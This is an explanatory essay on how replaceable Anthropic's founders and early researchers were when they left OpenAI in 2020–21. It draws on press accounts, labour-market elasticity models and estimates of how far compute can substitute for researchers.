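# How replaceable were Anthropic's founders and early researchers?

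## The people who left OpenAI and the question of their replaceability

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of language models (programs that read and write text). Its founders had just left OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that later released ChatGPT, when they started the company in January 2021. Some had led the work on GPT-3, the strongest language model of its day, and others had run OpenAI's safety and policy work. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors, and people still argue over whether its founding sped up AI development. Part of that argument is about money and company policy. Another part is about what the founders would have done if Anthropic had never existed, and how much of their work other people would have done in their place.

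### GPT-3 and how engineers build such models

GPT-3 dates from May 2020. A model like this is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, according to *Anthropic*, an investment firm's profile of the company by Guo, Ao and colleagues, updated in 2026. Engineers set most of these values in a stage called pretraining, in which the program works through an enormous body of text and guesses each next fragment of a word from the fragments before it. After every batch of guesses, it adjusts its parameters slightly to make the right answers more likely. Pretraining a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Researchers call this processing power compute.

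Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, training data and compute grow. In the simplest version, the error L depends on the compute C as L = a × C^(−b), and researchers estimate a and b by training a series of small models. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. This is a small gain for ten times the money, but because it is predictable, a laboratory can estimate what an expensive training run will yield before paying for it.

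The formulas also show why replaceability is hard to judge here. If a model's quality depends mostly on compute, then much of what made GPT-3 good belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and, as Guo and colleagues recount, supplied it with supercomputing on its cloud service. The people who left could take their knowledge of how to run such a project, but not the machines.

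### Who left, and what they had done

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. The company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction together with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably do more research and less product development. Amodei had trained as a biophysicist and came to OpenAI from Google in 2016. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, he ran both the safety team and a team that studied scaling laws. He therefore worked both on safety, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable or controllable, and on capabilities, which aims to make them more able, most obviously by training larger models. Several of the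 people who followed him had also done both kinds of work.

His sister Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 from the payments company Stripe and managed engineers and recruitment. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote in a 2026 article, republished by To Vima, that she co-led the language-model project with Alec Radford, the researcher who had laid the groundwork for the GPT series. By the time she left, she was vice president of safety and policy.

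Tom Brown worked most directly on GPT-3. He was one of OpenAI's first twenty employees, left for Google, and returned in 2018 as research engineering lead, according to Mint's *IPO*. He then led the engineering of GPT-3, according to La Nación's *Quiénes son los siete fundadores de Anthropic que se convirtieron en multimillonarios*. Benjamin Mann was also an engineer on the project and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

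Two theoretical physicists, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, worked on scaling. McCandlish built a team at OpenAI to study the science and scaling of machine learning. Kaplan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, contributed to GPT-3 and to Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. He did this work as a consultant, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so OpenAI lost part of his working time and Johns Hopkins lost some as well.

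Chris Olah joined OpenAI from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in 2018. He led work on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, had joined in 2016 and directed policy. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it listed its team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws, interpretability and "Learning from Human Preferences", the technique of training a system on people's judgements of its output.

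The remaining names come from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread opened on the day of the announcement. One commenter passed on a report by the writer Gwern that Brown, McCandlish, Mann and the researcher Tom Henighan had left. Another used LinkedIn profiles to date three more departures: Daniela Amodei in December, Nicholas Joseph in January, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had worked on policy, in February. LinkedIn dates are rough, but these fit departures spread over about ten weeks. The thread also lists two people who left OpenAI around that time but did not join Anthropic: Jacob Jackson, who started his own project, and Paul Christiano, who headed the team working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

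### Seven, eight, eleven or fifteen

Most accounts name seven founders: the two Amodeis, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Olah and Clark. Mint also gives seven in its report on the papers Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Guo and colleagues add Mann as an eighth. Nobody disputes that he joined at the start, only whether he should be called a founder.

Estimates of how many people left in total vary more, mainly because writers stopped counting at different dates. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the Amodeis and "at least nine other" employees in June 2021, so its eleven was a minimum. Hagey and Jin write of the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others, which makes about thirteen. Guo and colleagues count Dario Amodei and 14 others who "eventually" left to join him, so their total of fifteen may include later departures.

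An estimate of what OpenAI lost has to start from particular people and the work they did, so this section counts eleven named people: the seven founders plus Mann, Henighan, Joseph and Askell. For most of them, the role and approximate departure date are known. Kaplan is included only as a consultant. Eleven is a minimum, and fifteen serves as an upper bound for the first wave.

Not all of the eleven were veterans of machine learning. According to La Nación, Kaplan spent roughly the first fifteen years of his career in academic physics. By his own account in Globes' Hebrew-language profile, *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, Brown hesitated for half a year over moving into AI research and then taught himself the subject. Within a few years he was leading the engineering of the field's largest model. If capable outsiders could rise that fast, OpenAI could hope to find more of them. But these examples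 are all people who succeeded, and no profile of Anthropic's founders gives the number who tried the same move and stalled.

### What replaceability means

Replaceability is the share of a person's contribution that someone else would have made if that person had been absent. A chemist whose rival publishes the same result a month later was almost wholly replaceable for that result, because the chemist only made it available a month sooner. Estimating replaceability requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had some fact been different. Here, the counterfactual is that Anthropic was never founded.

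The departures raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is what each person's next-best option was, meaning the job they would have taken had Anthropic not existed. Their own testimony bears on that, as do the careers of similar colleagues. The second is how good their replacements at OpenAI were. Replacement quality, q, is the successor's output as a fraction of the output of the person who left. If a researcher would have produced V in a year, the employer loses (1 − q) × V. The loss is slight if q is 0.9, but if q is 0.4 it affects the employer for years. Evidence on q has to come from hiring, the results of other teams and what OpenAI went on to produce.

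When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure, it also widened Mira Murati's job to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Sutskever and Radford stayed. The research staff therefore had managers from the first day, but that is weak evidence about q, because it does not show whether anyone who remained could plan and run the next large training run as well as the people who had run the last one.

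It is also unclear how much OpenAI had to replace. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei felt Altman underplayed his role, and that rivalry over credit helped cause the split. Radford's work came before the scaling effort that Amodei led, and Sutskever shared the direction of research. The size of OpenAI's loss in January 2021 depends on how much of the credit for GPT-3 belongs to Amodei's group rather than to Radford, Sutskever and Microsoft's computers.

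The people who left knew each other well, which complicates both questions. According to Globes, the Amodeis had managed the other founders at OpenAI, Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, and Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford during McCandlish's doctorate. The New Indian Express, following the New York Times, adds that Kaplan and Olah had once shared a house with the Amodeis. OpenAI therefore lost people who already knew how to work together, and eleven strangers would not have matched them at once, even if each was as good as the person they replaced. Because of these ties, the eleven probably would not have chosen their next jobs independently. If Dario Amodei had stayed, several of the others would probably have stayed too.

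Whether high replaceability is good depends on the kind of work. Someone worried about the speed of AI progress may be glad if OpenAI could not easily replace Brown on capabilities work but sorry if it could not replace Olah on interpretability.

### Three worlds without Anthropic

Instead of starting Anthropic, the founding group could have stayed at OpenAI or moved to another large laboratory, which in 2021 mainly meant Google Brain or DeepMind, Google's sister company in London. They could also have left the frontier, the small set of organisations training the most capable models, for a university, a safety nonprofit or another line of work.

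Made-up figures illustrate how much the choice matters. Suppose the group produces 100 units of capabilities work a year at any frontier laboratory, and their replacements at OpenAI produce 60.

If they stay, OpenAI hires no replacements, so replacement quality doesn't matter. The frontier has 100 units, all at OpenAI.

If the researchers move to Google, OpenAI has a gap of 40 and Google gains 100. The frontier as a whole loses nothing, even if OpenAI never replaces them. OpenAI's gap matters for how OpenAI would have fared, but it doesn't measure the field's progress. The figure of 100 at any laboratory is generous, because these researchers need an employer willing to spend heavily on one large model, and a new manager might have assigned them other work.

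If the group leaves the frontier, OpenAI has a gap and no other laboratory gains. This is the only case in which the frontier loses the group, so it is the only one in which it matters whether replacement hires close the gap for the whole field. Where the hires come from then matters as much as how good they are. If they are new to frontier work, the field is short by 40. If OpenAI hires them from Google, Google has vacancies worth 60 units, and the shortfall passes from one employer to the next until somebody from outside the frontier is hired. If no outsider is ever hired, the frontier is down by the full 100, however good OpenAI's new staff are.

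The eleven might have gone different ways. Kaplan had the clearest way out of the field because he was a professor at Johns Hopkins, with tenure according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Brown and Olah had worked at Google and could have gone back. A realistic counterfactual gives each person some probability of each outcome, with the probabilities correlated because of the friendships described above.

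The group's departure most resembled a move to another laboratory, except that the laboratory was new. OpenAI lost them, and within a few years they were working at the frontier again. Founding a company does not immediately add researchers to the field, so the number of people who knew how to train a GPT-3-like model did not change when Anthropic opened. By the time Anthropic announced its second large funding round, it had around 40 people, so roughly thirty had joined the original eleven, and each of them had been doing something else. A new employer can enlarge the field over time, because more jobs and higher pay may attract people who would otherwise have stayed in physics or ordinary software engineering. The size of this effect depends on how readily the supply of researchers responds.

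Replacing a researcher at one lab can mean taking one from another. Soon after Christiano left OpenAI, Jan Leike came from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's alignment team. In May 2024 Leike moved to Anthropic.

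## What labour-market theory predicts when a few researchers leave

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, distinguished three ways to count what a worker contributes: the simple view, simplistic replaceability and correct replaceability. Comparing each person who left OpenAI with a successor is one of these ways.

On the simple view, a worker's contribution is everything they do in the job, so the engineering of GPT-3 is Tom Brown's contribution. Under simplistic replaceability, we subtract what someone else would have done in the same post. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who saves nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. Replacement quality in this example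 is 0.9.

A correct estimate of replaceability must account for every other job that the decision affects. The successor's previous job may stay vacant or go to a third person. Pay may rise a little and attract someone from another field, or the charity may find nobody. MacAskill noted in a footnote that the real case can be "considerably more complex" than his example.

80,000 Hours sometimes gave its readers the simplistic version, and its other co-founder, Benjamin Todd, apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the top candidate is often much better than the next. He also objected to people taking harmful jobs on the grounds that someone else would do them anyway. If a worker's true effect is half of what it appears to be, half of a lot of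 harm is still a lot of harm. The same applies to researchers whose work some people consider dangerous. The people who built GPT-3 in 2020 still made a contribution, even though somebody would eventually have built a model like it.

### How many posts a field loses

In 2014 MacAskill and Todd asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what mainstream economics implies about how many jobs a line of work gains when one person joins it. The answer, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, was between zero and one, depending on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. If the same reasoning runs in reverse, one person leaving would reduce the number of jobs by between zero and one.

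Suppose a field employs N people, and pay has settled at the level where the number of people willing to work there equals the number employers want. One person leaves. Employers bid for a replacement, and pay rises by a small fraction x. The higher pay attracts e_S × N × x people from outside, where e_S is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing people changes when pay changes by one percent. It also leads employers to give up e_D × N × x posts, where e_D is the elasticity of labour demand, the same measure for the number of people employers want (taken here as a positive number). Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the abandoned posts together make up for the person who left:

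e_S × N × x + e_D × N × x = 1

Hence N × x = 1/(e_D + e_S), and the number of posts the field loses is

e_D × N × x = e_D/(e_D + e_S).

If the elasticities of labour supply and demand are equal, each departure reduces employment in the field by half a job on average, and newcomers fill the other half. In the simplest case, half of departures reduce employment by one job each and the other half leave it unchanged. If employers adjust only occasionally, most departures change nothing and a few remove several jobs at once, but the average is the same. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that if a thousand extra workers would change employment, one extra worker has a thousandth of that effect in expectation.

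In an illustrative field of 200 people, ten leave and e_D is 1. If e_S is 2, pay rises by about 1.7 percent, employers cut 1.7 percent of posts, or 3.3, and 6.7 newcomers arrive. If e_S is only 0.2, pay rises by about 4.2 percent, employers cut 8.3 posts, and fewer than two newcomers arrive.

So far the newcomers count as equal to the people who left, because O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's model assumes workers of roughly the same skill. To relax that assumption, let q be a newcomer's output as a fraction of a leaver's. At e_S = 2 and q = 0.5, the 6.7 newcomers do the work of 3.3 leavers, so the field loses the output of 6.7 of the 10 people who left. When n people leave, the loss is n × [1 − q × e_S/(e_D + e_S)].

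| Output lost when ten people leave (e_D = 1, illustrative) | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_S = 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| e_S = 0.2 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 |

Differences in the quality of the replacements can double the loss when supply is elastic, but they hardly affect it when supply is inelastic, because there are then hardly any replacements.

Economists have few useful estimates of these elasticities. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan reports estimates of 0.13 to 0.45 for whole economies, but these mostly capture whether people work at all. Someone choosing between AI research and a software job probably responds more to pay than someone choosing between a job and none. Estimates for single employers vary widely. Falch (2010) put the elasticity of labour supply to an individual Norwegian school at 1.4. For nurses and individual hospitals, Sullivan (1989) found 1.3 to 3.8, and Staiger and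 colleagues (2010) found 0.1. If e_D is 1, each nurse who leaves reduces a hospital's staff by about a fifth of a post at an elasticity of 3.8, and by nine tenths at 0.1. The estimates differ this much even though nursing is a large occupation with good records, so any figure for the few people who could train a GPT-3-like model in 2021 deserves much less confidence.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects labour supply to be elastic where skills transfer easily between industries, as in banking and consultancy, and inelastic where workers strongly prefer one sector, as in charities. AI research has some of both characteristics. Physicists and software engineers can move into it, as Kaplan and Brown did, but they need time to learn. Over a few months e_S was probably close to the low end of the example, and over several years it was probably a good deal higher.

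In this model, Anthropic's founding also increased the demand for researchers. If a new employer wants m more researchers at any given level of pay, pay rises until the field has grown by m × e_S/(e_D + e_S) people, and other employers have fewer researchers by the rest of m. Roughly thirty people had joined the original eleven by Anthropic's second large funding round. If all thirty posts were new research posts and e_D was 1, the field grew by twenty people at e_S = 2, and other employers gave up ten. At e_S = 0.2, the field grew by only five. So if outsiders could easily have replaced the founding group at OpenAI, Anthropic's hiring also added more people to the field. The founders being highly replaceable therefore doesn't imply that their company made little difference to the number of people working on frontier models.

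### Where AI laboratories depart from the model

The derivation assumes many employers, many similar workers and pay that adjusts freely, but only a handful of organisations were trying to train models on the scale of GPT-3 in early 2021. The extreme case is monopsony, a market with a single employer. A monopsonist has to raise everyone's pay to attract another recruit, so it hires fewer people than competing employers would. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan concludes that one extra worker then has a slightly larger effect on employment, because the cost of an additional hire climbs more steeply than the supply curve. This looks mistaken in the simplest case. If supply and demand are straight lines of equal steepness, one extra worker adds half a job under competition but only a third of a job under monopsony, because the employer's marginal-cost line moves sideways by half a worker rather than a whole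 one. Likewise, a departure under monopsony would reduce employment by a third of a job. The laboratories did compete for staff, as Brown's moves from OpenAI to Google and back show, so the true effect was probably closer to the competitive one.

Sometimes the number of posts does not depend on pay. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers each year, and when one applicant drops out, the next takes the place. A laboratory whose investors have paid for a set number of research posts is similar, because a departing researcher's salary pays for a successor. Here e_D is close to zero, so the field loses almost no posts, and the whole loss comes from replacements being less good than the people who left.

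The loss is much larger if an employer hires everyone who meets a fixed standard. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that by his account was growing as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Taking or leaving a job at such a firm doesn't affect whether anyone else is hired, because the firm hires every qualified applicant anyway. In the formula, e_D is infinite and each departure reduces the number employed by one. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts this for highly specialised jobs and mentions GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had trouble finding people who met its criteria. If OpenAI in 2020 was already hiring everyone it could find who knew how to train very large models, ten departures left it ten people short.

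A commenter called Paul replied to Kuhn that employers do not keep their standards fixed. A firm hires people who will earn it more than they cost, and who qualifies depends on how crowded the field is. As people leave, slightly weaker candidates become worth hiring. Each firm may believe that it applies a constant standard even though the field as a whole behaves much as supply and demand would predict. Todd, commenting on the same post, put the effect of one entrant in ordinary job markets at between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs. Paul's objection is convincing for a firm like Jane Street, which competes with many others for similar people, but it is less reassuring for OpenAI. A laboratory that lowers its standard fills the post with somebody less able, so part of the loss is in the quality of the replacement.

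The effect of a departure also depends on seniority. Turning down a place at medical school does not change the number of doctors, because another applicant takes it. A qualified doctor who quits does reduce the number, by about 0.6 of a doctor on Gregory Lewis's estimate, which O'Keeffe-O'Donovan considers reasonable. The supply-and-demand model works best for entry-level jobs and worst for people with rare experience. Several people in the founding group had held senior posts at OpenAI. Companies often fill such posts from within, which moves the vacancy to a lower level where recruiting is easier. This maintains the number of staff but puts people in jobs they have never done before.

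Losses can also build up as a vacancy passes from one employer to the next. Suppose a research lead who produces 10 units a year leaves OpenAI. OpenAI recruits a replacement from Google, who produces 8 units at OpenAI but produced 7 at Google. Google fills that post with a university researcher, who produces 6 there but produced 5 at the university. The university then hires a new graduate, who produces 4. OpenAI is down by 2, Google by 1 and the university by 1, so the total loss is 4, twice OpenAI's own loss. If the university cannot fill its post, it loses 5 and the total is 8.

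### A successor with the same skills and different aims

Leaders do some of the work themselves, but they also decide which work gets done, and a successor may decide differently. MacAskill relies on a similar distinction when he argues for earning money in order to give it away. A graduate who takes a highly paid job and donates two thirds of her income is replaceable as an employee but not as a donor, because the person who would otherwise have had the job would probably have kept the money.

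Dario Amodei ran both OpenAI's safety team and a team that studied scaling. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a research head directs 100 units of work a year, 30 on safety and 70 on capabilities. An equally able successor puts 10 into safety and 90 into capabilities. Overall replacement quality is 1, so the laboratory has lost nothing by the earlier measure. But replacement quality is one third for safety work and about 1.3 for capabilities work. This also complicates the comparison with a world in which the group stayed at OpenAI. Frontier laboratories would have the same researchers between them, but different people would choose OpenAI's projects.

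But a leader's aims may have less influence than the example implies. OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft and needed more, and any research head would have faced pressure to build larger models. Amodei helped direct the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 while he was responsible for safety, so his concerns evidently did not stop him from scaling. Laboratories can also hire people for the aims they hold, as OpenAI did with Leike.

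The counter-argument is strong for how much a laboratory spends on large models but weaker for everything else. Investors care whether the next model is better, but they are unlikely to have a view on whether five or fifteen people should study interpretability, so a research head has some freedom there. Higher pay also probably does less to increase the supply of suitable successors. If a job requires someone who can run a large research programme and cares a great deal about safety, higher pay attracts more people with the first quality but not many more with the second. People's aims probably made the most difference for the few in the founding group who set research directions, such as Amodei and Olah, and less for engineers following someone else's plan, because their successors could follow the same plan.

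### Whether compute can stand in for researchers

A laboratory short of researchers might buy more compute instead. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suspects that demand for labour is fairly inelastic in knowledge-based industries, because people are the main input and employers have little to use in their place. AI laboratories are unusual in that they also spend heavily on compute.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising employer raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. At zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and extra compute alone achieves nothing. A standard formula for research effort, F, is

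F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the two have equal weight, the laboratory starts with one unit of each, and half the researchers leave. If σ is 2.58, the laboratory needs about 62 percent more compute to get back to the same research effort. If σ is 0.5, no amount of compute is enough.

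*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the source of the value 2.58, which it presents as a first empirical estimate. Whitfill and Wu were studying whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more hardware, but the same quantity applies when people leave. They used annual figures on headcount, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, to measure how compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages. That relative price fell sharply over the period, and compute per employee rose steeply. In their baseline model, they interpret this as laboratories using more of the cheaper input and estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

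Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current models, and that these become more expensive as the models grow. It therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the economic model does not allow negative values. By this estimate, researchers and frontier experiments are close to perfect complements.

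The results differ largely because the models count different things as inputs, and the data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. It also makes training compute appear on both sides of the second equation and cancel out. The estimate therefore depends only on how headcounts moved with relative wages after controlling for training compute, and contains almost no information about experiments.

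The baseline estimate of 2.58 has weaknesses. Laboratories spent more on compute partly because scaling laws made larger models look like a good investment, and they might have done so even if wages had stayed flat. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowers the estimate to 1.49, and a different method of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across their checks, but that description doesn't fit the last figure well.

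Later papers have not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and treats it as unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier training runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models shortages of labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems as separate bottlenecks. These papers are theoretical and do not provide a better number for 2021.

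If people and compute were complements, the effect of the departures depended on which of them OpenAI lacked. It would have lost little output if its researchers were already waiting for machines, but some output with every departure if machines were sitting idle. If they were substitutes, OpenAI could have made up for part of the loss with Microsoft's supercomputers. When laboratories can easily use compute instead of people, e_D is higher and more posts disappear after a departure. The number of lost posts then overstates the lost output, because compute takes over some of the work.

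Even a reliable σ would describe average employees. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled, and their headcounts include product and operations staff, so Tom Brown counts the same as an office manager. More compute might well make up for losing ten average employees but not for losing people who know how to diagnose a failing training run.

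## What the founders said and what similar colleagues did

If compute could not easily have replaced the founding group, it matters where they would have worked without Anthropic. The founders have often explained why they left OpenAI but have said little about where else they might have gone. Their reasons still narrow the possibilities. Someone who left because she distrusted OpenAI's leaders would probably not have stayed there much longer, and someone who wanted to study very large models could not have done so at a university that couldn't afford to train one.

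### The reasons they gave

In May 2021 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the split, reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's 2019 investment. Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in his notes on the company, *Anthropic AI*. The Amodeis gave a milder account a year into the company's life, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela Amodei said that seven people had moved over together to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and its safety. Her brother said that they had already been making this bet inside OpenAI, by combining large models with safety research, and had come to want an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with it in mind.

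Dario Amodei compared large models to infrastructure. A laboratory has to build them, just as it has to run an office and a computing cluster, but he thought the important work was what researchers then do on top of them. He gave a similar explanation in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said the group believed more strongly than most of OpenAI that adding compute would keep improving models almost without end, and that models also needed alignment. The people who believed both, he said, trusted each other.

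The seven founders discussed this together in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic filmed some years later. One recalled that scaling research at OpenAI had begun within the safety team Dario Amodei started, because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help others take safety seriously. Another said they had scaled up language models because the existing ones were too weak for training on human feedback. Their safety work therefore already included training large models. Any job that let them continue it would have given them a great deal of compute and produced capabilities work as well. Most of them would therefore probably not have gone to a small theoretical institute, although one might expect safety-minded researchers to choose one.

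By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing openly, and the founders' explanations for leaving had become more personal. In a Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today, Dario Amodei asked why he should argue with someone he doesn't trust and doesn't share a vision with, and said each side should do its own thing. Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford's business school that the founders were "running towards something" rather than away (McDowell, 2026). But in the filmed conversation a founder, apparently also Daniela Amodei, said the group could not keep doing its work "at the place we were doing it". Which remark is closer to the truth affects whether she would have left OpenAI without Anthropic. She would have left if working there had become impossible, but she might have stayed if Anthropic was merely more attractive.

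### How far to trust these accounts

The 2022 interview is the founders' account closest to the events. But the Amodeis were recruiting at the time, and the episode included a segment on careers at Anthropic, so they had good reason to talk about research rather than quarrels. Later they had reason to stress safety. Hagey and Jin describe a brand strategy that casts Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

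The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) put Olah's net worth at just under $8 billion in June, the week Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would still leave Olah about $1.6 billion if his whole fortune is in Anthropic shares. Giving away shares also does not reduce his interest in the company's reputation.

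Hindsight is harder to correct for than the founders' financial interest. A founder who seems to be Dario Amodei said in the filmed conversation that doing things a different way had come to seem "inevitable", but it is easy to believe that about a decision that worked. The conversation included nobody who had considered joining the group but stayed at OpenAI, and who could have described how close the choice had been.

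The breakdown of trust is the best-supported part of the story. Amodei describes it, and Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies. The concern for safety also predates any company that could profit from it. Amodei and Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of practical research problems, while they were at Google. But concern for safety cannot be the whole reason for leaving, since Amodei could have kept raising his objections from inside, as he had for four years.

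### Whether better terms would have kept Dario Amodei

Hagey and Jin recount several earlier occasions when Amodei nearly left or bargained over staying. In 2017 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, suggested selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered quitting. In 2018, after Elon Musk had left OpenAI, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed and told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and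 Sutskever, and the truce that followed lasted a few months.

The argument began when Brockman wanted to join the language-model project. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused, and Altman pressed him to give way. Daniela Amodei offered to step down as joint head of the project if Brockman joined. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. This mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman eventually gave in.

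The Amodeis won this dispute, so control of the language models cannot by itself explain why they left. The damage the dispute did to their relations with Brockman and Altman probably mattered more. A few months after the 2019 promotion, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. He said another executive had told him so, but Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who knew nothing about it. In March 2020 Altman asked his senior staff to review each other, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way.

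Late that year, when the group was already planning to leave, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. He might have stayed on those terms, but Altman would have had to give up his authority over research and sideline or remove Brockman, a co-founder. A chief executive would be unlikely to agree to this. Even if Altman had agreed, the deal might have kept Amodei at OpenAI for another year or two at most, since neither of their earlier bargains had held.

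A short delay could still have mattered, because OpenAI would probably have kept nearly the whole group through its next round of large models.

Anthropic might not have existed if Altman had met Amodei's terms, or if the group had left, or wanted to leave, but couldn't raise enough money. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing companies that try to improve the world by selling products from companies that work for the public good, for example through safety research. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Given this preference, he might well have started a small laboratory if he had failed to raise money for a large one. The individual founders' next-best options matter most in the case where funding failed, because each of them would have had to choose again.

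### The founder who did not want to leave

In the filmed conversation, one founder said they "didn't want to leave" OpenAI. This founder had joined because it was a nonprofit where one could focus on safety, but had come to find it a worse fit and trusted Dario and Daniela Amodei on the decision to go. The founder was not sure that more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research.

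The transcripts of the conversation do not identify the speaker. The reference to Dario and Daniela rules out the Amodeis, and Kaplan is unlikely because he was a professor who consulted for OpenAI. That leaves Brown, McCandlish, Olah and Clark. It matters a lot which of them it was, because the frontier would have lost GPT-3's lead engineer if Brown had gone to a nonprofit that didn't train large models, but nobody who trains models if Clark had.

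Another founder said that none of them wanted to start a company but they felt it was their duty, and Kaplan said he would never recommend founding one. Reluctance makes founders look unselfish, so these general statements deserve little weight. The account of the nonprofit proposal is more persuasive because it describes a particular argument that the speaker lost, and because the doubt about adding laboratories is awkward for Anthropic, which added one.

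This founder says the group chose a company after being honest about the constraints. The main constraint was probably the cost of compute, since two other founders mention AI's need for capital. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for large models. Anthropic's founders had seen this happen and had little reason to think donations would pay for a model like GPT-3.

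But a small safety nonprofit was feasible. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and sat on OpenAI's board, had founded a philanthropy concerned partly with the dangers of advanced AI, and wealthy donors were putting more money into the subject in 2021. A nonprofit of ten or twenty people could have employed researchers who study existing models or write about policy. Engineers whose main skill was running very large training jobs would have had much less to do there and a strong reason to go elsewhere.

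### OpenAI's approach in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and approached Dario Amodei about replacing him as chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. According to The Information, Sutskever, who was then a board member, later said in a deposition that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the merger, which might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Philipp Dubach writes on his personal blog that Amodei declined both proposals, and takes this as evidence that Amodei's concern for safety was sincere.

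Anthropic may well have been interested at first and then refused, so the two accounts can both be true. Sutskever was involved, but on OpenAI's side, so he can report how Anthropic's people responded to the board but not what they said to each other. Dubach was not involved, and his inference about Amodei's motives overlooks simpler motives. By 2023 Amodei had his own company, with investors and customers, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave unless Altman came back.

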